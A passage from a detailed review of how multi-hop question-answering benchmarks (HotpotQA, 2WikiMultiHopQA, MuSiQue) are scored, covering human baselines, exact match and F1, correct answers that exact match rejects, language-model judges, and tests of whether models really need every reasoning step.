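| MuSiQue | Crowd workers combined single-hop questions | F1 | Supporting paragraphs | Field in the data |

### What people score on the three sets

The three papers measured human performance in different ways. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions. They then scored the original worker's answer against whichever new answer matched it best, which gave an answer F1 of 91.40. The human score therefore benefited from extra reference answers that systems don't get.

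They also calculated an upper bound by treating each worker's answer as the prediction and keeping the best score for each question. The result was 98.77, which means that at least two people nearly always agreed. An individual could expect a lower score.

Ho and colleagues tested people on only 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Trivedi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same workers 125 questions from each of the three sets. They calculated the human score by comparing the most frequent of three answers with the stored reference, and the upper bound by using whichever of the three scored best.

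| Answer F1, same workers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Upper bound | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

HotpotQA's human score is about seven points lower here than in its own paper, probably in part because the workers had to match the stored answer. Trivedi and colleagues kept only the seven out of fifteen workers who had scored above 75 on all three datasets in a trial round. With 125 questions per dataset, chance could explain the differences in human scores, including MuSiQue's lower one.

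Models have passed these human figures on 2WikiMultiHopQA. One of Trivedi and colleagues' models reached an F1 of 87.7 after training on the full dataset, and the official page lists a 2023 system, Beam Retrieval, at 90.87, above even the upper bound. The system isn't necessarily a better reader than a person, because it can learn from 167,000 training examples how the dataset writes its answers, while a crowd worker sees some instructions and a few examples. Reading well and knowing how the answers are written both raise an F1 score, and knowing how they are written matters even more for exact match.

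### The case for exact match

Exact match takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time, is easy to inspect, allows comparison with older results and is hard to inflate with long answers. These are good reasons to keep it, though some have weakened since 2018.

When the alternative was paying people to grade answers, cost decided the choice in favor of exact match. HotpotQA's script is 130 lines long, and an ordinary computer can score all 7,405 development questions with it in seconds. But running the system being tested also costs money. If it searches repeatedly and writes long passages of reasoning before it answers, having a language model check the answer may add relatively little to the total cost, because the answer is a small part of the text.

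Exact match is also deterministic. The same prediction and reference always get the same score if the code stays the same, so a change in the score must come from the predictions. But its errors are systematic, so they don't partly cancel out over thousands of questions as random errors do. For example, a rule that rejects "10 pounds" when the reference is "ten pounds" will penalise a system that writes numbers as digits whenever the reference spells them out.

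Anyone who doubts a result can compare the two strings and see why they didn't match. This is probably the best argument for the method, since a language model's score may be hard to explain, or to reproduce after the owner changes the model. But people still have to check, and the DROP leaderboard's maintainers needed weeks to trace its faults even though the code was public.

Comparison with older results is easiest on HotpotQA, which has had one official exact-match rule since its release. Even there, scores are comparable only within the same setting, because the baseline's score nearly halved when it had to search for the paragraphs instead of receiving them. 2WikiMultiHopQA has two official scoring scripts. MuSiQue has no original exact-match results, so scores on it can only be compared with those from later papers that used the same code.

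The last advantage, resistance to long answers, is real. A system that lists five bands, one of which is Malfunkshun, rightly gets zero, but so does one that gives the right band in a full sentence. Researchers can avoid this by asking for only the answer, though the score then depends partly on whether the system follows that instruction.

So the case for exact match is strongest when a developer compares versions of one system that answers in a fixed, short format. It is weaker for comparing systems that phrase their answers differently, and weaker still as a measure of how many questions a system got right.

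### What researchers report now

Exact match and F1 remain common on all three datasets. Among the 2026 papers, *FlowSteer* applies its own version of both to HotpotQA. PyTerrier, a toolkit for building search systems, has an extension for retrieval-augmented generation that computes exact match against a list of references, as SQuAD's script does, so it can accept aliases if the user supplies them. The extension's F1 code comes from HotpotQA's script.

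Other measures now appear beside exact match and F1. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, has separate tables of 2WikiMultiHopQA scores by exact match, F1, accuracy and "string accuracy". String accuracy is another name for containment match, which accepts a prediction if it contains the reference answer. "Accuracy" is ambiguous because authors may use it for a string-matching rule or for the verdict of a language-model judge, so readers have to check each paper.

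Wizwand has several exact-match tables for MuSiQue, and their best scores range from 22.92% to 77.2%. Differences between systems may explain much of this range. But some systems may have been given the paragraphs while others had to search for them. The tables don't adjust for this, so the scores aren't comparable just because they are all exact match.

Many results also come from only part of a dataset. Wizwand's *SOTA Multi-hop Reasoning benchmarks and papers with code* has tables for samples of 500 questions from each of the three sets, all scored by accuracy. Smaller samples save money when every question requires several model calls, but they make the score less certain. If a system gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 4.4 points either way with 500 questions, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.1 with HotpotQA's full development set. Two systems tested on the same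 sample can be compared somewhat more precisely, because neither gets easier questions, but a lead of one or two points on 500 questions is still weak evidence that one is better.

Joint scores seem to be reported less often now. Beam Retrieval has the highest answer EM (88.47%) and supporting-fact EM (95.87%) on 2WikiMultiHopQA's official leaderboard, but its evidence and joint columns are empty. One likely reason is that joint scores require extra output. A system has to submit a list of sentences for HotpotQA's joint score, and triples as well for 2WikiMultiHopQA's. A language model normally returns only text, so it has to be made to produce these in the right format, whereas exact match needs only the answer.

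## Correct answers that exact match rejects

Most questions have more acceptable answers than a dataset stores. When a system gives one of the missing answers, exact match scores it as wrong, which is a false negative. To count false negatives, researchers first have to decide which answers to accept, and they have not all used the same rule.

### When two answers are equivalent

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define answer equivalence relative to a question and its passage. A prediction can replace the reference answer if it meets two conditions:

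- It contains at least the relevant information that the reference answer contains.
- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive amount of superfluous detail.

The relation is asymmetric, because a prediction may improve on the reference. One SQuAD question asks which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, and the reference answer is "HIV/AIDS". The raters accepted the prediction "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". If the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would arguably fail, because it leaves out a cause. Exact match and F1 don't capture this asymmetry, because swapping the two strings changes neither score.

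Two answers can be equivalent without naming the same thing. If the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" is as good an answer as "secondary school teachers", although it names a type of school, not a group of people. Conversely, "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are the same person, but only "Samuel Clemens" correctly answers a question about the writer's birth name.

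A prediction can also be correct without being equivalent to the reference answer. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) discusses a question about what Beijing was previously known as, whose reference answer is "Peking". "Jicheng" is correct too, but it is a different former name, so someone who only compares it with "Peking" could fairly reject it. And if the reference is wrong, any prediction equivalent to it is also wrong. Bulian and colleagues had raters compare predictions with references, whereas Kamalloo and colleagues had people decide whether predictions were correct, so the two studies count slightly different things.

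Bulian and colleagues asked raters to compare predicted answers with reference answers that they did not match exactly. The raters considered 55% of these pairs equivalent. They saw the question, the passage and both answers, and first decided whether the prediction was a completely different answer. If it wasn't, they decided whether it could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous.

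All these predictions came from extractive systems on SQuAD, the setting exact match was designed for. One of the systems, built on the language model XLNet, scored 88.6% by exact match and 96.7% by human judgement. Exact match therefore rejected about 8% of the system's correct answers, even though the questions had three reference answers on average.

More recent rules tend to be looser about detail. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of conversations with retrieval systems, instructs its language-model judge to accept equivalent names, spellings, dates and number formats. The judge must also allow extra details if they don't change or contradict the answer, but fail a response that offers several possible answers without choosing one.

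### Kinds of rejected answers

The table gives an example of each main kind of false negative. The units example comes from Bulian and colleagues, and the Firth of Clyde example from *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020), a user study on HotpotQA. The rest come from Kamalloo and colleagues.

| Difference | One answer | Another answer |
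|---|---|---|
| Another name | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | B. R. Ambedkar |
| Synonym | a virtual reality simulator | a virtual reality world |
| Extra or missing words | Firth of Clyde | Firth of Clyde, Scotland |
| Answer inside a sentence | 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 |
| Numbers and units | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m |
| Coarser or finer date | 1960 | July 4, 1960 |
| Coarser or finer place | Camping World Stadium | Orlando, Florida |
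| Incomplete list of references | six strict nature reserves in the Philippines | a reserve that is not among the six |

The faults of normalisation, such as "s-block" against "s block", add to these.

Some of the pairs are equivalent for almost any question, but others are equivalent only for some questions. "1960" is a reasonable answer to when the 50th star was added to the US flag, but not to a question about the exact day. Kamalloo and colleagues also treat "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent. By Bulian and colleagues' definition, "1524" could replace "the 16th century" but not the reverse, because the century omits information.

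The same asymmetry applies to categories. *PoTRE* (2026), a study of reasoning methods, counts "Aspergillosis" as correct when the reference answer is "Fungal infection", since aspergillosis is a fungal infection. If the reference were "Aspergillosis", "Fungal infection" would be a poor answer. The paper's other examples of correct answers that exact match rejects are much easier to accept, and include "7/5" for "1.4" and "Option I" for "I".

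Two terms can be interchangeable as answers to one question but not to another. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gives "nuclear weapon" and "atomic bomb" as equivalent answers that exact match would treat as different. Either term works for a question about what destroyed Hiroshima, but a hydrogen bomb is also a nuclear weapon, and people don't usually call it an atomic bomb.

Lists of occupations are hard to judge even for people who know the rule. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question about the profession that Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared. The reference answer is "actor", and a model answered with actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer. A language-model judge accepted this answer, but the human annotator rejected it. The rejection fits Bulian and colleagues' second condition, because the longer list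 implies that the two men shared all five professions.

### People re-mark the answers to Google queries

The EfficientQA competition of 2020 produced an early large comparison between exact match and human judgement. Systems answered questions from Natural Questions, and most tracks limited system storage. The organisers scored the systems by exact match, with up to five reference answers per question, and then sent the predictions of eight leading entries to human raters (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*).

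Three raters judged each prediction. They made sure they understood the question, searching the web if necessary, and noted whether it was ambiguous. Then they rated the prediction definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some interpretation of the question) or definitely incorrect. A prediction counted as definitely correct if at least two raters said so.

Microsoft's UnitedQA had the highest exact match score, 54.0%, followed by Facebook's Hybrid with 53.9%. Human raters reversed that order, judging 65.8% of UnitedQA's answers and 67.4% of Hybrid's definitely correct. They also reversed the order of two much smaller systems. One from University College London and Facebook led one from Naver by 33.4% to 32.1% on exact match, but trailed it by 39.4% to 42.2% in the human marking.

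Counting possibly correct answers would raise the top two scores to 78.1% and 79.9%. Many of those answers depend on ambiguity in the question, so the scores that count only definitely correct answers are a better guide to how often exact match rejects correct answers because of their wording.

Min and colleagues then examined 50 questions where exact match had rejected an answer that raters judged definitely correct. In 60% of them, the prediction and the reference meant the same thing, as with "around 930 BCE" and "about 930 BCE". In 14%, one answer was more precise than the other.

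These systems had learned from Natural Questions, so they had seen what its answers look like. Kamalloo and colleagues examined what happens when a system hasn't. They randomly selected 301 of the 3,610 questions in the open-domain test set and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, and answered from memory. The zero-shot version received no examples, and the few-shot version received 64 sample questions with answers in its prompt.

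The 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair without knowing which system it came from or whether the answer was a stored reference, and they could use a search engine to check it. They disagreed on 202 pairs, which a third person settled. Kamalloo and colleagues then added the accepted answers to the references and scored all 12 systems again.

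The table shows six of them. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the false-negative rate, which is the share of a system's correct answers that exact match rejected.

| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 31% |
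| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 26% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |

DPR, which copies its answers from passages, gained least from the human marking. Averaged over all 12 systems, the gain was about 24 points.

Human judgement also changed the ranking of the models. Few-shot InstructGPT was second to last by exact match and first by human judgement. EMDR², which had been first, tied for second with FiD-KD, and zero-shot InstructGPT rose from last to a tie for fourth. The rank correlation with human judgement was only 0.23 for exact match and little better for F1, at 0.37.

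Most of that disagreement comes from the two versions of InstructGPT. Without them, the published scores of the other ten systems give a correlation of about 0.64. Exact match was fairly useful for comparing systems that had all learned the dataset's style, but it failed badly when the comparison included systems that had not.

InstructGPT's first place is less certain than its large gain. It led EMDR² by 2.7 points, or about eight questions, and annotators disagreed about many more answers than that. But their disagreement could not plausibly explain the zero-shot version's 59-point gain.

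### What the 493 rejected answers were

Kamalloo and colleagues manually classified 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% were semantically equivalent to a reference answer, meaning that they expressed the same thing in other words. This group included answers with a few words added or removed (11.4% of all 493), reference answers contained in an explanation (10.1%) and alternative names (9.3%).

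Another 20.6% were answers to list-style questions, including open-ended ones. For instance, "the United States Postal Service" is a correct answer to a request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, but the references did not include it. Differences in the precision of dates and places made up 15.0%, and ambiguous questions and wrong references together about 14%.

So at least a third of the rejected answers were not paraphrases of the reference. Even a perfect test of whether an answer means the same as the reference would reject the Postal Service if the only reference named another monopoly. Accepting such answers requires more references, or a judge who knows whether the answer is true.

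Kamalloo and colleagues tested three automatic evaluators on the 493 answers. BEM, a classifier that Bulian and colleagues had trained to recognise equivalent answers, still rejected 217 of them. InstructGPT and GPT-4, used as judges, rejected 149 and 137. All three accepted most of the answers that differed in wording or precision, but they did less well on lists and little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong references.

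Their rankings were much closer to the human ranking, with correlations of 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for InstructGPT and 0.79 for GPT-4. But they also accepted wrong answers. People marked 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers wrong, and Kamalloo and colleagues found claims in 47 of these that they could not attribute to a source. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM 18 and GPT-4 nine. So InstructGPT scored its own zero-shot answers at 77.1%, the highest score of any system, while people scored them at 71.4%.

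Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the test on CuratedTREC 2002, a collection of 444 questions from the old TREC evaluations. Its reference answers are regular expressions, which are formal patterns for matching text. The researchers ran seven of their systems on it and again had people judge the 1,872 distinct answers the systems produced.

The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. They still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Exact match underestimated it by much more on Natural Questions, but part of the difference may be because ambiguous and outdated questions had already been removed from this collection.

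Kamalloo and colleagues also compared the new systems with the original TREC entries. By pattern matching, the best entry from 2002 scored 88.1%, higher than all seven new systems. But human judges rated both versions of InstructGPT above it, and gave the few-shot version 92%. Pattern matching therefore failed to show that InstructGPT had improved on a system twenty years older.

### False negatives on multi-hop questions

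Kamalloo and colleagues studied simple factual questions and wrote that multi-hop reasoning needed a similar analysis. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), who had earlier tested whether multi-hop systems can also answer the simpler questions inside a multi-hop question, at first scored HotpotQA answers only by exact match. They added a more flexible measure after an error analysis showed that many partly matching answers should have counted as correct.

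*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* reports that graduate students tested on 2WikiMultiHopQA averaged 80.7% by exact match on the answers but only 57.7% on the evidence triples. Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues conjectured that the evidence score was low mainly because a person can have several names in Wikidata, while the reference triples use only one. This problem seems to have affected the answer scores less, since the students' F1 on answers was less than two points above their exact match.

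Figures in *ConRAG* (2026) support the conjecture. The paper tests whether systems can recover the chain of facts that connects two entities. LightRAG, an existing system, reproduced at least one stored link exactly for 496 of 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. For another 96, it found a stored link but worded it differently. On MuSiQue, the corresponding numbers were 276 and 36. Wording therefore affected almost one question in ten on 2WikiMultiHopQA, though LightRAG more often failed by producing no chain.

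*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gave an early measurement of how often exact match rejects correct answers, using a sample that included multi-hop questions. Four language models were each given a question, some retrieved passages and a plain instruction to answer. The sample had 100 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TopiOCQA, a set of questions from conversations, and included only cases in which the search had found the right passage. People judged 961 of the 1,200 responses correct, and exact match rejected 78% of those. It accepted only one of the 239 wrong responses.

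Adlakha and colleagues examined the 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less. About 61% were more elaborate than the reference answer. For example, one HotpotQA question asks at which theater the composer and lyricist of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist. The reference answer is "Ars Nova Theater", and the model Alpaca gave that name in a complete sentence that also included the composer's name and the city.

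Ho, Huang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and measured each dataset separately. Xanh Ho also led the work on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They gave the models about 1,000 questions from each dataset, together with the passages, and asked them to reason step by step. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, then re-marked all the answers that exact match had rejected, and only those. The difference between the exact match score and the judge's score therefore consists entirely of rejected answers that the judge considered correct.

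| Model | HotpotQA: exact match | HotpotQA: with judge | Correct answers rejected | 2WikiMultiHopQA: exact match | 2WikiMultiHopQA: with judge | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1% | 84.6% | 92% | 6.9% | 66.4% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.8% | 75.5% | 80% | 10.1% | 46.7% | 78% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4% | 91.5% | 58% | 33.1% | 78.5% | 58% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2% | 82.4% | 50% | 36.4% | 60.4% | 40% |
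| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4% | 88.7% | 36% | 52.7% | 68.6% | 23% |

The rate depends far more on the model than on the dataset. Gemma 2 9B scores well above Qwen 2 72B on both datasets by exact match, but Qwen is better on both according to the judge.

The samples left out yes/no questions, which exact match usually scores correctly. Including them would lower these rates, especially on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has many of them.

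The figures also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers from all four datasets, and the average correlation with their verdicts was 0.85 for the Qwen judge and 0.22 for exact match. The 0.22 probably understates how well exact match works. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in this sample matched a reference exactly, although the model scored 61.0% by exact match on one of the datasets and 34.2% on another. The sample must therefore contain an unusual number of questions on which exact match fails.

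Another check of a judge on HotpotQA is more reassuring. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports that a manual review of 100 verdicts by Gemma 2 27B found a false-positive rate of 4% and a false-negative rate of 1%. Errors of that size would hardly affect the table, where the two scores differ by at least 16 points.

The evidence for MuSiQue is less direct. *MARCH* (2025) reports that a system called CLARION, averaged over three language models, scored 20.6% by exact match and 59.4% by F1. The answers without an exact match therefore had an average F1 of about 49%. A two-word reference inside a six-word answer would score 50%, so many of these answers may have been correct but too long. But a wrong answer that shares half its words with the reference would score the same, so the difference between exact match and F1 can't show how many were correct.

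By contrast, most of the rejected answers examined in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) were real failures. The paper describes CARL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use search tools, which scored 30.4% by exact match on 500 MuSiQue questions. Two annotators sorted 100 of its 348 rejected answers by cause. They attributed 48 to irrelevant search results, 14 to badly formulated queries and 7 to a wrong answer despite the right context. These 69 were real failures, so exact match could have rejected at most 31 of the 100 unfairly.

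### Asking for a short answer

One defense of exact match is that most of these false negatives would disappear if the prompt asked for only the answer or showed a few examples.

Adlakha and colleagues tested models on the full HotpotQA development set. Flan-T5, whose training data included HotpotQA, scored 58.1% by exact match, while the chat version of Llama 2 scored 1.4%. Yet their answers contained nearly the same share of the words in the reference answers, 71.3% for Flan-T5 and 69.8% for Llama 2. Almost all of the 57-point difference in exact match seems to come from how the models wrote their answers.

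*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) suggests that few correct answers might be rejected if extra words were allowed. It scores a system based on GPT-4o-mini by containment match, which allows extra words, and by a language-model judge. With 1,000 questions per dataset, the system scored 49.1% by containment match and 50.2% by the judge on MuSiQue, and 73.0% and 74.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, the judge's score was about three points higher.

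But these are net differences, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. On MuSiQue's three-hop questions, the judge accepted 50.6% of answers and containment match accepted 44.0%, so at least 21 answers were accepted only by the judge. On the four-hop questions, the judge accepted three points fewer than containment match. An overall difference of one point is also smaller than a typical judge's error rate.

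Badshah and Sajjad's human check suggests that containment match can still reject more correct answers. They also used containment match, which they called exact match, because their models wrote long answers. On HotpotQA, its agreement with the majority of three human annotators was between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across their experiments, they found only 11 false positives among 7,500 verdicts, so nearly all the errors were correct answers that did not contain the reference string.

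The most direct test of the reply, though on Natural Questions, comes from Kamalloo and colleagues, who ran InstructGPT with and without examples in the prompt. Adding 64 examples raised exact match from 12.6% to 33.9% but accuracy by human judgement only from 71.4% to 75.8%, so the examples mainly taught the model how to write its answers. Even with the examples, exact match rejected 55% of the model's correct answers, about twice the rate for most of the systems trained on the dataset.

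Examples can show a model that answers should be short, but not whether the reference answer to a particular question is "Kidman" or "Nicole Kidman", whether it is a year or a full date, or which item the dataset's makers chose from a long list. A shorter format most directly fixes answers that contain the reference answer inside an explanation, but these were only about a tenth of the 493 answers that Kamalloo and colleagues classified.

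How much remains also depends on the dataset. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examines benchmarks that ask for short answers to questions about images. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in images, a language-model judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the answers that the official scorer had marked wrong. On the machine-generated part of ChartQA, a benchmark about charts, the judge accepted at most 4%.

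## Correct scores that were not earned, and faulty reference answers

When exact match gives a point, the prediction is nearly always the same answer as the reference. But that answer may be false, the system may not have reached it by the intended steps, and the supplied text may not support it.

One HotpotQA question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The player is Buddy Hield, and the reference answer is the Sacramento Kings. That was right in October 2017, the date of the copy of Wikipedia that Yang and colleagues used, but Hield has since changed teams. A system that answers "Sacramento Kings" still gets a point, whether it found the answer in the two paragraphs that support it or produced it from memory without using them.

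### Answering from one paragraph

HotpotQA's question about Mother Love Bone can be answered from just one of its two paragraphs. The intended reasoning uses both, going from "Apple" to Andrew Wood and then from Wood to Malfunkshun. But the paragraph about Malfunkshun's album also mentions Wood's later band and his death in 1990. A reader who has only that paragraph can't check the detail about "Apple", but would still answer "Malfunkshun".

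Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% of a sample of 100 development and test questions needed only one of the two paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that shortcuts work on far more of the dataset. Their single-hop BERT model reached an F1 of 67, about as good as the best multi-hop models of the time. People answered over 80% of the questions without seeing all the necessary paragraphs. The estimates probably differ so much because one paragraph can be enough for a good guess without settling the question. According to Min, Wallace and colleagues, single-hop reasoning can work when a question asks for a specific type of entity, or when some of the facts are redundant.

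In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar model, which scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on their own dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. They took the lower score as a sign that many of their questions need several steps. However, they had already kept the easy questions out of the test set by moving every question that a single-hop model solved into the training set. These made up 154,878 of the 192,606 questions they generated, or about 80%.

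Trivedi and colleagues explain why questions with more steps don't solve the problem. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, working through all *k* of them succeeds with probability at most *p*ᵏ, while the shortcut succeeds with probability *r* regardless of *k*. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, working through the steps is more likely to succeed than the shortcut for two steps (0.81) and three steps (0.73), but less likely for four (0.66).

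They therefore built MuSiQue to make *r* small. Before joining two questions, they hid the name that links them, so that "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" would no longer name Nujoma. They discarded the second question if trained models could still find the answer among ten paragraphs, which left only 26.5% of the second questions. They also discarded opening questions that models could answer without any text.

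To compare the three datasets, they trained models that lacked something a proper reasoner needs.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question, no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model that never saw the question got an F1 of 50.1. It also identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0, so these must differ noticeably from the distractors, the irrelevant paragraphs mixed in with them. MuSiQue takes its distractors from paragraphs that support other questions. When Trivedi and colleagues took them from all of Wikipedia instead, the one-paragraph model's score on MuSiQue rose from 32.0 to 41.7, and the model without the question identified supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 instead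 of zero.

### Disconnected reasoning

The DiRe score in the table comes from *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), an earlier paper by the four researchers who built MuSiQue. "DiRe" is short for disconnected reasoning, in which a model doesn't use one supporting fact to find or interpret another.

The test divides a question's supporting facts into two parts, *F*₁ and *F*₂. The model *M* answers the question *q* twice, each time with one part missing from the context *C*:

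$$a_1 = M(q,\, C \setminus F_1), \qquad a_2 = M(q,\, C \setminus F_2)$$

The test keeps whichever answer the model scored higher and marks it in the usual way, here by F1. If that answer is correct, the model produced it without receiving both parts together. For the Mother Love Bone question, the paragraph about Malfunkshun would probably be enough.

A model can also identify supporting facts this way, by listing those it finds in each incomplete context and combining the lists. Trivedi and colleagues used a model that scored 93.0 on HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs, 98.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA's and 63.4 on MuSiQue's with this method. A good evidence score, or a joint score based on it, therefore doesn't show that a model connected the facts.

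MuSiQue's DiRe score for answers is lower partly because the dataset is harder overall. When given all the paragraphs, the same model scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, so the DiRe score is about 80% of the ordinary score on both. Models get fewer points from disconnected reasoning on MuSiQue, but these results don't show that a larger share of their points comes from connected reasoning.

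### Guessing and remembering

Besides yes/no comparisons, 2WikiMultiHopQA, by Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues, includes comparison questions that name both candidates, such as "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?", so a model can guess between them. Comparisons make up 51% of the dataset. If nearly all of them offer two choices, guessing at random on them would score about 25% overall, close to the 27.0 F1 of the model that saw only the question.

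The official baseline did worse than a coin toss on these questions, scoring 26.5% by exact match on ordinary comparisons and 18.5% on those that also require finding a linking entity. This is probably because the test set contains only questions that an earlier model got wrong, and a similar model tends to make the same mistakes.

A model can also remember answers from its training. Multi-hop questions in MuSiQue are often built from the same single-hop questions, so a random split would put some of the same material in both the training and test sets. To prevent this, Trivedi and colleagues kept the training set free of any single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph that occurs in the other sets. When they tried a random split, F1 rose from 32.0 to 85.1 for the one-paragraph model and from 3.4 to 69.5 for the model that was not given the question.

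This precaution only works for a model trained solely on MuSiQue's training set. A large language model has also learned from public text, which normally includes Wikipedia and may include the benchmark's own files. MuSiQue's single-hop questions were already public in five older datasets. Remembering a benchmark item is especially useful under exact match, because the model may reproduce the wording of the reference answer as well as the fact.

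### Taking the evidence away

A more direct test is to remove a necessary piece of evidence from a question that a model has answered correctly, then ask again. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, did this with three current models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They call their measure the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR):

$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i \in I^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

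*I*⁺ is the set of questions the model answered correctly with the full context, and *H*ᵢ is the set of evidence pieces for question *i*. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without piece *h*, and 0 otherwise. If a question has two pieces and the model fails only when one particular piece is missing, the question contributes 0.5. A BNR of 100% would mean the model needed every piece.

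As a control, they also removed a similar amount of irrelevant text. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

| Dataset | Correct with full context | Correct with one piece removed | Correct with irrelevant text removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (790 questions) | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA (300) | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (300) | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |

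Removing irrelevant text made almost no difference, so the evidence mattered. But even on MuSiQue, nearly three quarters of the models' correct answers stayed correct after Tao and colleagues removed a supposedly necessary paragraph. MuSiQue's filters removed shortcuts that 2021 models could use, but newer models have more knowledge and may use others. MuSiQue's lead over the other two datasets is also uncertain, because Tao and colleagues removed whole paragraphs from MuSiQue but only the annotated sentences from the others.

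A model with a low BNR may still have used the evidence. It may have used the paragraph when it was there and relied on memory when it wasn't, or another paragraph may state the same fact. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that BNR doesn't show whether the model used a step internally. Even so, a low BNR shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the model needed all the steps.

They then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that answering them requires every step. They replaced real names with invented ones so that models couldn't recall the answers, and split some facts into statements that a model has to combine. They also added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In their example, a man's son wrote a manuscript displayed at the Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote one displayed at the West Museum. A model that just looks for a museum now finds two, and has to identify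 which relative the question is about.

With the full context, the models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, and the average BNR was 94.4%. About two thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the end of one of the added paths.

In a test on 73 of the questions, BNR was 23.3% on the original versions, 57.9% with the new names and split facts, and 91.3% when the competing paths were added as well. The competing paths account for about half of the increase, which suggests that models had often picked the only plausible candidate. The rest could come from the new names, which block memory, or from the split facts, since the test introduced both together.

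### When the answer is in the text but the fact is not

A simple way to check whether a text supports an answer is to search the text for the answer string. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) measured how reliable this is in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini to break MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions into steps, and retrieved three passages at each step. At each of 6,404 steps, they checked whether the expected intermediate answer occurred in the passages found so far. They also gave the passages to a language-model judge, without the expected answer, and asked it whether the step's question could be answered from them.

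The string was present at 59.8% of the steps, but the judge considered only 49.1% answerable. The two methods agreed on 80.8% of the steps, which implies that about 15% contained the string but were judged unanswerable, and about 4% were judged answerable without containing the string. So, if the judge was right, about a quarter of the string matches were misleading.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 92% of 200 steps. It was too strict in 12 of the 16 disagreements, so the real gap is probably a little smaller. The judge rated 68.5% of first steps as answerable but only 18.5% of fourth steps, because a search for a later step depends on the answers to earlier ones.

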